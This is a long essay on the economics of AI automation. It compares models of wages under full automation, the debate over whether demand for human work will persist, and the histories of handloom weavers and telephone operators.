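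In the model, while A_r is low, capital earns more alongside people, so none of it goes into automated production and improvements in A_r don't affect wages. Wages could therefore rise for a long time and still fall later. Once both methods are in use, all extra capital goes into automated production, so the total amount of capital no longer affects wages, and saving more would make the economy richer without raising pay.

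The model assumes that both methods make the same product, so there is nothing that only a person can do, and that buyers don't care whether a person did the work. It also assumes that all workers are alike and that capital moves instantly. It leaves out land and energy, and including them could make the outcome worse. The growth rates are assumed too, although firms and governments can influence them by choosing whether to develop tools for people or replacements for them. The author thinks deliberate policy could keep A_h growing fast enough. The model shows that wages depend on how fast the two kinds of technology improve relative to each other, but it can't show which is improving faster.

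### Wages while people still have some tasks

Economists' more elaborate models differ on whether wages would rise or fall. Much of the difference comes from how much work remains for people in each model.

In the most optimistic result, which concerns partial automation, Autor and Kausik (2026) show in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share can raise wages, since a smaller share of a much larger output may be worth more. Suppose each worker has 10 units of capital and output per worker is 10^(1−s), where s is the labour share. The wage is then s · 10^(1−s). It rises from 1.51 to 1.60 as the share falls from 60% to 43%, then falls to 1.50 at 30% and 0.79 at 10%. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth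 between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

This is good evidence that automation does not always lower pay. But it comes from decades when no machine was a general substitute for people, just as there was no general substitute for horses in the nineteenth century. In the simple case above, wages fall to zero as the labour share does, unless capital per worker grows fast enough to compensate.

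*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also distinguishes the wage from labour's share of income. Under its central assumptions, AI raises the wage but reduces labour's share, and each effect depends on a separate threshold for how easily AI can replace labour.

Average pay can be misleading in such a world. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do a random 90% of tasks, a job with ten core tasks has a 35% chance of disappearing (0.9^10). Labour income per remaining job can then rise because fewer jobs are left. For example, if total labour income halves while three-quarters of jobs disappear, the average doubles.

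*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models the approach to full automation. It assumes that tasks are complements, so each is worth more when the others get done. According to Smith's summary, wages can rise without limit as long as a few tasks remain that only people can do. If machines take over the last task, labour abruptly goes from complementing machines to being a poor substitute for them, and wages collapse, though not to zero. *The economics of transformative AI*, which summarises a talk by Korinek, describes the same pattern.

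Two papers from 2026 suggest that such tasks may not protect people for long. One of them, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predicts that pay will fall towards the cost of compute for tasks whose output can be measured, and rise with the economy for tasks whose output can't. If a breakthrough then made a task's output measurable, pay for that task would also fall towards the cost of compute.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI improves by learning from data that the economy generates as it runs. If tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, wages grow without limit. If tasks are hard to substitute, the economy does more of whatever is scarce, including the tasks people do. This may help wages at first, but it also produces the data from which AI learns those tasks, and wages stagnate in the long run. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, such complementarity between tasks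 protects workers for as long as some tasks stay human.

### Wages when machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (2025) is a paper by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. It assumes that AGI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy and sheltering people. He calls other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, supplementary.

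Restrepo explains why compute eventually goes into every bottleneck, even those where people have a comparative advantage. If AGI left some bottlenecks to people, its output would keep growing while theirs stayed fixed, and the fixed part would hold back everything else. This is consistent with standard trade theory, in which a large enough country produces both goods and its costs set their relative price. Tractors similarly did both ploughing and hauling.

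A worker is then worth the compute that her work saves. If replicating her most compute-intensive task takes α units of compute, and one more unit of compute adds A to output, her wage is at most A · α. In the same way, a horse was worth at most the fifth of a tractor-day that it replaced. Wages stop growing with the economy, and the labour share goes to zero because compute keeps expanding.

That could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all computers together perform about 10^21. By these estimates, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. If software can do people's jobs with much less computation than a brain uses, the change would come sooner.

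Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers moved into a zone without AGI, they would produce what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must contribute at least as much outside the zone as inside it. Since wages equal contributions, total wages are at least as high as before AGI. The proof covers workers as a group, so some workers' wages could still fall sharply.

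It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Horses could not have set up a tractor-free zone because they needed pasture, stables and human care, all of which had become more valuable in other uses. Similarly, the zone would not protect wages in the LessWrong model, because workers there would need equipment that earns more elsewhere. Restrepo expects any loss to be limited, because AGI would also help increase the supply of land and energy, and because the combined income from wages and these resources would still rise. That rise in combined income would help only people who own some of the resources.

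The economist Robin Hanson had already published a model without this protection in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output and that computers keep getting cheaper. At first, computers complement people, and wages rise with the economy. Once computers can replace people directly, investors keep adding machine workers until a worker, human or machine, earns only enough to justify the price of a machine. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, which he assumes halve every two years, and could fall below what people need to live on. In the same example, economic growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year.

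*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) bases its argument on the scarcity of land. Suppose land accounts for 10% of output, and its supply and the level of technology are fixed. If the economy then multiplies both its capital and its labour, including AGI workers, by 1,000, wages fall by half. Doubling productivity would cancel that fall, so Barnett expects new technology to keep wages up for many years, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output from the same inputs by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, and he doubts that physics allows anything close to that. Once innovation runs out, wages fall to the cost of maintaining the cheapest worker. In a purely human economy that cost is human subsistence, because people who earn less die and labour becomes scarcer, but with AGI it is the cost of running a machine.

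Barnett guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The 20-year estimate probably rests on his argument that companies could copy AGI workers much faster than anyone could build the railways and factories that make labour productive. His other argument, about physical limits, can hardly explain it. The shortage of railways and factories would be temporary, and AGI might help to end it by speeding up construction. Barnett has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect full automation to make wages collapse, but they think most people will be much better off because they will have other income.

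## Why has human work survived earlier machines, and could that change?

In several economic models, wages can collapse once machines can do everything, but people have made such forecasts for two hundred years and most adults still work. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo gave up his earlier view that machinery was good for everyone and warned that it could make part of the population redundant. Mokyr and colleagues conclude that the machines of the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale unemployment, although they ruined some trades. Later warnings also failed, but they predicted different things and failed in different ways.

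### Keynes, the 1964 letter and Leontief

John Maynard Keynes wrote "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" as lectures in 1928 and revised it in 1930, as the Great Depression set in. He thought technological unemployment would pass, so the essay's reputation as a false alarm about it is a little unfair. He attributed the unemployment to "growing-pains", because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He was wrong about the long run, since he expected people to work about 15 hours a week within a century and full-time employees still work more than twice that.

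Conversable Economist traces the mistake to a hidden assumption that people would eventually have enough. Anyone content with the goods of 1930 could work far fewer hours now, but few people would give up today's medicine, housing and telephones.

Others were more pessimistic during the Depression. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the US government's labour statistics, expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them. Part of the worry was that tractors were driving people as well as horses off the land. Within a decade, the war had given nearly all of the displaced people work.

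In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter called "The Triple Revolution". It predicted that computers joined to automatic machinery would produce almost without limit and need less and less human labour. The signatories argued that wages could then no longer distribute what the economy produced, and they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. American unemployment averaged 5.2% in 1964 and 3.5% in 1969. A tax cut and the Vietnam War contributed a lot to the fall, so it doesn't prove that automation was harmless, but the trend the letter described did not appear. A commission that Johnson set up in 1964 reported two years later that slow growth in demand explained unemployment better than machines did.

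Leontief wrote in 1982 that each business cycle was leaving American unemployment higher than the last, and at first he seemed to be right. The rate stayed above 10% from September 1982 until June 1983. It then fell, and Conversable Economist counts several later periods at 5.5% or lower. There is more support for his worry that the gains from machines would go to a few people, since income inequality did rise.

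Mokyr and colleagues observe that such fears often surface when growth is weak. The 1964 letter is an exception, but Keynes, Clague and Leontief were all writing in or near a slump, when it is very hard to tell whether people are out of work because demand is weak or because machines have replaced them. High unemployment is therefore poor evidence that machines have become a general substitute for human work.

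### What kept people employed

Mokyr and colleagues argue that early fears about machines replacing workers did not come true mainly because the machines could do only a few of the things people did. A mill with power looms still needed mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the mill and accountants to keep the books. Everything else that has kept people in work depends in some way on these limits on what machines could do.

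The simplest mechanism is that people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. Suppose a yard of cloth takes two hours to weave, labour is the only cost, and customers buy 100 yards, which makes 200 hours of work. A better loom halves the time and so the price. If customers now buy 300 yards, weavers have 300 hours of work. But if a second improvement halves the time again, and customers buy only 400 yards because they already own plenty of shirts, the work falls back to 200 hours.

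The economist James Bessen found that as automation advanced in textiles, steel and cars, employment in each industry first rose and later fell. The economist Brian Albrecht summarises the textile case in *You are not a horse* (2026). Power looms cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but employment rose for decades because demand for cheap cloth grew rapidly. Once buyers had nearly all the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced employment. So a rise in employment after automation, which some people now point to among programmers, may only mean that an industry is still in its first phase.

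New tasks are a second reason human work has survived. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe automation in terms of two opposing effects: machines take over existing tasks, and new tasks appear that people at first do better than machines. David Autor and colleagues compared census job titles and estimated that about six in ten Americans at work in 2018 did a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. Some of those titles must be new names for old work, but entirely new work has appeared before. Children of handloom weavers became telegraph operators, which no economist of the time foresaw.

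New tasks won't necessarily go to people, however. In many models of automation they do so by assumption, because people can do every task while machines can do only some. A general substitute for human labour would reverse that, and could take on new tasks as soon as someone thought of them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough.

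A machine that takes over only some of a job's tasks can still raise or lower its pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Neil Thompson compare bookkeeping clerks with warehouse workers. Accounting software took over the easy part of bookkeeping, so the remaining work required more skill. Fewer people qualified for it, and wages rose. Inventory systems took over the hard part of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and its pay fell.

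When demand for one kind of goods runs out, spending can move to something else. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Most consumer spending in 1929 went on physical goods, but roughly two-thirds now goes on services. Economists have attributed such shifts to goods getting cheaper relative to services and to people wanting different things as they get richer. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri separated the two effects and found that rising incomes accounted for more than 75% of the movement between sectors.

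Leontief knew about this shift and did not think it would last. In a short 1983 article he agreed that people would buy more services, but he expected services to need less labour too, and gave banking and secretarial work as examples. He was right about typists, but the service sector as a whole went on hiring, presumably because so much of its work was beyond the computers of the 1980s and 1990s.

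### Albrecht's three conditions

Albrecht builds these mechanisms into an argument that people will not go the way of horses. He asks what it would take for demand for human labour to disappear altogether. Every purchase contains some labour, not only from whoever sells it but from everyone further back. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the farmer, and a little from whoever built the lorry. Total pay in the economy is then:

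total labour income = total spending × Σ (share of spending on each activity × share of labour in that activity)

He argues that this would reach zero only if AI displaced workers in the activities where it is good, customers spent none of the money they saved on anything involving human work, and growth in total spending failed to make up the difference. He thinks all three are unlikely to happen together.

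His evidence is that the saved money has so far gone to people. American industries that buy the most software relative to their size pay 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% for those that buy the least. Service industries also pay workers a larger share than goods-producing industries do. But software firms and banks hire expensive people to work with the software, so the comparison mainly shows that software has complemented workers. It can't show what would happen if software could do their work.

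Albrecht also points to fields such as surgery, aviation and structural engineering, where one mistake can destroy the value of everything else. Customers there will pay for human supervision however cheap AI becomes. But this argument depends on whether people or machines are more reliable, so it could come to favor machines. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell noted that a person who is slower or less accurate than the machines around her might lower the quality of the whole product. Firms would then exclude her even from the tenth of the job she could still do.

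To show how extreme a collapse would have to be, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, including software, law, medicine, logistics and most management. The remaining 15% of spending goes on things like care for the elderly, teaching in person, skilled trades and live performance, and at least 30% of that pays for human labour. Labour's share of income is then at least:

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

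He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is a bound only if one accepts his 15% and 30% figures. Anyone who thinks machines could also take over most elderly care would use smaller numbers. The calculation does show that a small sector that still employs people is enough to keep the total above zero.

Whether a labour share of 4.5% would be a disaster depends on the size of the economy. Labour's share is now around 60%, so total pay would stay the same if the economy were about 13 times as large (60 ÷ 4.5). That would take about 130 years at 2% annual growth, 27 years at 10%, and ten years at 30%. If labour's share fell faster than this, total pay would drop first and might recover later. Albrecht is right that labour's share can fall while total pay rises, but a few performers and surgeons could receive most of that pay.

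Zero is also an odd standard for a comparison with horses, which never became obsolete by Albrecht's definition. American farms still had 12% as many horses and mules in 1960 as in 1920. A labour share of 4.5% would be a larger proportional fall, to less than 8% of today's share. Most workers care about whether their own pay covers their upkeep, and it can stop doing so long before the last human job is gone.

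### Work that people want a person to do

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect that the 15% will survive. He told Patel that a horse was only a means to an output. Nobody buying a loaf cared whether a horse or a lorry had delivered the flour. In his view, people differ from horses only if customers value the person as part of what they are buying, so that replacing her makes the product worth less. He accepts that his argument fails if this isn't true of enough jobs.

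Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes artists, tailors, nurses, teachers, therapists and hotel staff. He estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. A doctor could belong to this sector even if AI made every diagnosis, as long as patients would pay extra to hear the result from a person. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

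Imas predicts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more to spend and will spend more of it on services from other people. The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas claims only that labour's overall share of income will stay substantial, not that it will stay as high as it is now, and he limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on exporting standard goods could suffer.

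People eventually tire of most goods, but Imas argues that rivalry keeps them from tiring of these, because people want what others want and can't have, and they never tire of being ahead. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with 118 people and a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random between $1 and $15. Anyone who had written a higher figure bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not.

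A second experiment tested whether envy was the cause. Online, 446 people said what they would pay for a print of a painting, depending on how many of three other people might lose the chance to buy it. When participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, they offered about $3.67 if only one might lose out and 68 cents more if all three might. When the others wanted it less, the number who might lose out made no difference. About half of the first group raised their offers when more people might lose out, and a fifth lowered them. In another test, with 100 people, the prospect that only 60 could buy raised the median offer by 50%. In an essay, Imas writes "nearly doubles" about what seems to be the same result.

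None of these careful experiments compared a person's work with a machine's. Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition trainers, made in factories, that sell for many times the price of almost identical pairs. A company can ration a machine-made product too, and it keeps the extra money.

The link to AI comes from a later experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human artist's print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas thinks people see AI art as something anyone could reproduce, whatever the seller promises. In the interview with Patel, he described what appears to be the same work, comparing a single copy with 500, and said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. This discrepancy matters because a 21% gain would let sellers of machine-made goods profit from exclusivity too.

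Other experiments are less encouraging for him. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to assess a story and make decisions involving real money. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), readers who knew that AI had written the story found it less authentic and less evocative. Yet they gave up as much of their payment as other readers did to find out how it ended, even though 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI writing. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued human-labelled art more highly only when they saw it next to AI-labelled art. If AI-made goods become normal and shops stop labelling them, the premium could shrink. These experiments all concern small purchases of art and stories, and they may be a poor guide to whether a frightened patient wants a human nurse.

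Horses have something like a relational sector of their own, because people want horses rather than machines for some uses, such as jumping fences in front of an audience. As Americans got richer after 1960, they kept more horses for pleasure, as Imas would predict. But on Kilby's figures, the country had only about a tenth as many horses per person in 2003 as in 1910.

### Trammell's doubts

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, had published the main case against this view a few weeks before Imas's essay. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) begins by making the optimists' argument better than most of them do. Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods K and from human work L according to:

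u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, and it rises when someone invents new kinds of goods. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is e^(−K/N) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human work. With L fixed at 1, we can calculate the share of spending that goes to people as machine output, K, grows.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share if N stays at 10 | Labour's share if N grows in step with K |
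|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people get bored because they have so many of the same machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. They spend nearly all their money on concerts and conversation, even though they never needed human work. In the last column, inventors keep coming up with new things for machines to make, so people don't get bored and labour's share dwindles.

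Trammell thinks history looks like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would end up spending their money on singers. Today the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. In the United States, all of arts, entertainment and recreation comes to 1.1% of national income, and wages in that sector to less than 0.6%. He makes the same point with soft drinks. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of the American market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Its share fell because rivals kept inventing other drinks, not because its loyal customers left.

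Trammell also argues that customers' limited time would restrict demand for the human touch. Today people mostly buy labour without having to notice it, because the worker's contribution is already in the product. If labour's only remaining value is the human touch, customers must spend time with it that they could use for other things. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and Trammell expects that in the long run rich passengers wouldn't take the human driver even for free. Appetite and space at home are also limited, so a dinner cooked by a person takes the place of one that might taste better.

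Things other than people will also stay scarce. Richer customers could spend their money on beaches, historical objects, minerals and patented goods rather than on human work. Money could also go to contests such as lawsuits, advertising and war, in which each side has to outspend the other no matter how much both already spend.

Finally, rich people may not want to consume much. Some compete by owning companies rather than by hiring musicians, and because they save more than others, they accumulate more of the wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial arts instructors but leaves most of his fortune in Meta, where it can finance more data centres. Such investment has supported human workers so far because people were needed to build the data centres. If machines could build them, two people racing to own the most capital might be enough to push labour's share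 of income towards zero. Imas replied that returns would fall as capital became plentiful, which would give the rich more reason to spend.

Trammell's conclusion is about labour's share, and he thinks wages might well rise while it falls. But he uses the horse to explain how wages could also fall. Breeders still produce racehorses, but if the number of horses had never fallen, owners would now be willing to spend less on each horse than it costs to keep. Trammell thinks wages could similarly fall for everyone except, say, outstanding musicians. He also says that a labour share stuck below 5% would have much the same consequences for inequality and power as a share of zero. Albrecht offers nearly the same number, 4.5%, as a reassurance.

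Imas replied that Trammell was asking about the distant limit, while his own question was where spending and jobs go as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. He added that craftsmen lost out to factories when most families could barely afford a shirt, and that richer customers may behave differently. He suggested looking at what billionaires buy now, which includes a lot of handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

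Trammell replied in the comments that today's billionaires are a poor guide to future customers, because they choose among today's goods, while future customers will choose among goods that AI has yet to invent. Ever since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent more of their income on handmade things than the poor. The average person is now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet hardly any spending goes to performers. Studying a medieval lord with the same purchasing power as an American on $40,000 would do little to help predict how the American spends money.

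Imas and Trammell read the same study differently. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income fell anyway as the country got richer. Imas takes this to show that growth shifts spending towards labour-intensive goods. Trammell points out that technology lowered labour's share by more than this shift raised it.

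Trammell's argument about performers in the long run seems stronger to me than Imas's, but performers were a small part of Imas's case. The hard cases are nursing and teaching. Spending on both has grown enormously, but no machine could do the work during that time, so we can't tell from the record whether customers wanted a person or just had no choice. Chess is one of the few fields where machines have been far better than people for decades, and audiences still pay to watch people play. But the contest between people is the product in chess, and it would be rash to assume that patients would also pay for a person to do their blood test.

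### What a record of survival can prove

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that by 1900 the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, had held steady or risen for about 600 years, and that every prediction of their demise had been wrong. In an interview, the Hoover Institution also discussed the "horse doomsayers" of earlier times, who were repeatedly proved wrong as growing prosperity raised the demand for horses. The mechanisms that protected people had protected horses too, as when railways created demand for horses to make short hauls. For most of the nineteenth century, horses displaced by machines could move into comparable work, although Albrecht writes that they had none to go to.

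Such a record can be misleading. If we know only that something has lasted *n* years, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of lasting another *m* years. An observer in 1900 who applied the rule to horses' 600-year run would have put the chance that they would still have their work in 1960 at 601/661, or 91%. For people, counting about 250 years since the first factories, the chance of another 60 years is 81%. The rule assumes that the odds, though unknown, are the same every year, but the arrival of a new kind of machine changes them.

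The record shows that people are bad at recognising a general substitute for human work, since many mistook earlier machines for one. That is a good reason to start out sceptical when somebody claims that a new machine is one. But we would expect to see two centuries of partial substitutes whether or not a general one was coming, so the record can't settle which kind AI is without evidence about AI itself.

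Some common evidence doesn't help much. Albrecht cites an estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, but a technology can reach nearly every job and still automate only part of the work, as electricity did. A falling labour share is ambiguous for the reason Albrecht gives. Rising employment is ambiguous too, because employment in textiles rose before it fell.

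Trammell suggested to Patel that a more telling sign would be a product that needs no human labour anywhere in its supply chain. He said that no product has reached this point yet. Even for American computers and electronics, about half of the value still goes to labour, counting the people who made the parts and the machines. Once a product needs no labour, making more of it will create no work, however much demand grows. One such product would have little effect, but if many followed, including the machines that make other machines, cheaper goods would no longer protect workers as they did in Bessen's industries.

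Another test is whether firms that invent new products still need people for the unfamiliar parts, as they did with the telegraph. They should if AI is a partial substitute. If firms regularly gave such tasks to AI from the start, the second of the old mechanisms would be failing, even if total employment looked healthy. Comparing a worker using AI with the same AI working alone would also help. Albrecht accepts that the person's wage isn't justified if the pair does only slightly better than the AI.

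Among the farm horse's jobs, the one to watch was weeding between rows of maize, which tractors could not do before the Farmall. The equivalent for people may be work that customers prefer to get from a person even though machines can already do it. Imas proposes to measure this preference by asking buyers what they would pay for the same service depending on whether a person or a machine did one of its tasks. He says economists don't yet have such data, and without it neither he nor Trammell can say how many jobs depend on the preference.

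## What happened to workers whom machines replaced, and when did help come?

Human work as a whole has survived two centuries of new machines, but that did little to help people whose trade disappeared. How badly they fared depended on what other work they could find and whether anyone had to bargain with them. British handloom weavers spent decades asking Parliament for help. American telephone operators lost their jobs one city at a time. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast did best, because they agreed to new methods in exchange for payment before most of the machines arrived.

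### The handloom weavers

Hand weavers prospered most after machines took over spinning. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 the newest machines had cut this to 300. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, yarn became cheap and plentiful but still had to be woven by hand. Many spinners who had lost their work became weavers, since they could learn the trade quickly and practise it at home. Around 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. The experience persuaded many economists, probably including Ricardo at first, that machinery would always create work for the people it displaced.

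It did not do so for the weavers. The table gives their average weekly pay in old pence (12d made a shilling), not adjusted for changes in prices.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Their weekly pay | Weekly pay in cotton factories | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 121d | almost none |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 124d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75d | – | – |
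| 1833–34 | 250,000 | – | – | at least 100,000 |

Weavers' pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, while consumer prices changed much less. A parliamentary committee later found that a weaver's weekly income around 1800 would have bought 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat. By the early 1820s, the amount of food he could buy had fallen by 63%, averaged over four foods.

The dates only partly support Acemoglu and Johnson's link between this collapse and the power loom. About 85% of the fall in pay between 1806 and 1830 had already happened by 1820, when power looms were still few. Early power looms were also hardly faster than handlooms, and they did not become about seven times as fast until the mid-1820s. Even if each power loom in 1820 had replaced four weavers, together they would have done the work of about 57,000 people, while 240,000 were still weaving by hand. Overcrowding in an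 occupation that anyone could enter, along with the disruption of trade during the Napoleonic Wars, probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then kept pay from ever recovering.

The number of weavers kept rising while their pay collapsed, much as the number of American farm horses stayed high for years after their price fell. Some weavers refused to give up their independence for factory discipline, although by 1820 the factories paid about a quarter more. There were also few other jobs. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to take in so many men.

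### What the weavers asked for

The weavers mainly asked for a legal minimum wage. The House of Commons rejected a bill for one in 1808, and when weavers gathered in Manchester to protest, soldiers broke up the crowd and killed a man. The weavers had almost no other lawful way to apply pressure. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to bargain together. Employers who agreed among themselves not to hire each other's workers did not face similar legal trouble.

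In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking the knitting frames of employers who cut their rates or used them to make shoddy goods. They signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In 1812 the movement spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power-loom mills. The government sent thousands of troops to the affected counties, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York.

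After this defeat, many weavers concluded that they needed the vote before they could get anything else. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people met at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson think such protests helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery, along with the evidence of poverty he met as a member of a committee on the Poor Laws.

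Parliament did not look closely at the weavers' own case until 1834 and 1835, when a select committee took evidence from weavers, manufacturers and others in the trade. Its witnesses confirmed that wages had been falling since at least 1800. Some MPs proposed local boards to set minimum rates for weaving, but the Commons rejected them. A royal commission then spent several years on the same problem and reported in 1841 that the government could do little. It advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By the early 1860s hardly any of these weavers were left.

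The Factory Acts of the same years made factory work less brutal, but they did nothing for a man weaving at home for fourteen hours a day. Earlier Acts had set limits without effective enforcement. The Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rules. In 1847 another Act limited women and teenagers in textile factories to ten hours a day.

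*The Interplay among Wages, Technology, and Globalization* (Allen, 2021) describes the same thing happening in other hand trades. Women who made lace on a cushion could form about five meshes a minute. By the 1850s a steam-powered machine could make 40,000, and the price of plain lace had dropped from 100 shillings a square yard to sixpence. The women's earnings collapsed and their trade disappeared, while the men who ran the lace machines formed a union and earned high wages.

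Stocking knitters fared worse than the men in the lace workers' union, partly because weavers who gave up their looms crowded into knitting and drove down pay there too, since a knitting frame was easy to learn. By the 1840s poverty was widespread among the knitters. Conditions improved only when steam-powered factories replaced the frames, and collective bargaining developed in the 1860s, half a century after the Luddites.

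### Engels' pause

In 1820 handloom weavers made up about 10% of Britain's male workforce, so their losses were large enough to affect the national average wage. Allen calls the decades when output grew but average wages hardly did "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in 1845. In the 2009 article that introduced the term, Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

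In Allen's account, building workers' pay rose steadily and mill hands' pay rose after an early dip, while workers in the hand trades lost heavily. If everyone starts on the same wage, and four-fifths of workers then gain 20% while the other fifth lose 60%, the average rises by just 4%, which is far from what either group experienced. Each trade that mechanised also pushed people into the remaining hand trades, which is why Allen thinks the average could not rise much until factories had replaced most hand work.

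Economic historians have long argued about the size of the pause in wage growth, mostly because they disagree about prices. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several estimates of how much real wages rose between 1770 and 1833. One based on farm wages gives 8% with Allen's price index and 13% with Clark's. Charles Feinstein's series for the whole economy gives 21%, and Clark's own series gives 40%.

Clark's figure is much higher, but it is still only about half a percent a year. His series also shows little increase until well into the 1810s, and the rival series show little until the middle or late 1820s. Nearly everyone accepts that wages grew steadily from the later 1830s, and nobody disputes the collapse in weaving. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been in his late fifties by the time wages in general were clearly rising. Mokyr and colleagues, who are much less worried about machinery,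 also accept that labourers waited longer than an average working life for wages to reflect the new productivity.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the weavers had no new tasks to move into, too few job openings elsewhere, and too little power to claim a share of the gains. Here they follow the historian E. P. Thompson, who stressed that weavers lost control over their time and family life as well as their income.

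It is hard to tell from this case how much each condition mattered, because both were missing. A legal right to bargain might not have done much for 240,000 people working in separate cottages in a trade anyone could enter. A minimum rate could have helped those who kept their orders, but it would also have made the power loom more attractive to their employers. Acemoglu and Johnson also claim that factory owners could have chosen machines and working arrangements that were better for workers. This is more convincing for hours and safety than for the loom itself. Mills could still run profitably after the later Factory Acts shortened hours, but nobody had an alternative machine that would have kept hand weavers competitive.

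### The telephone operators

The telephone company AT&T employed more people than any other American firm in the early 1920s, and about half of them were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all were young white women born in the United States, and the company hired no Black operators until after 1940. Operators made up about 4% of working women in that group, but turnover was so high that perhaps one in seven women born around 1900 did the job at some point.

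The automatic exchange replaced telephone operators by letting callers dial numbers themselves. Inventors had it working in the 1890s. AT&T began to recommend it for large cities in 1917, because the number of possible connections, and with it the cost of operators, was growing faster than the number of customers. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchanges switched in 1978.

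Within a city, however, the change could happen in minutes, as engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. The company first spent two or three years getting approval, installing machinery and giving out new telephones, so operators could often see the change coming. But they had little chance to bargain over it, because company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

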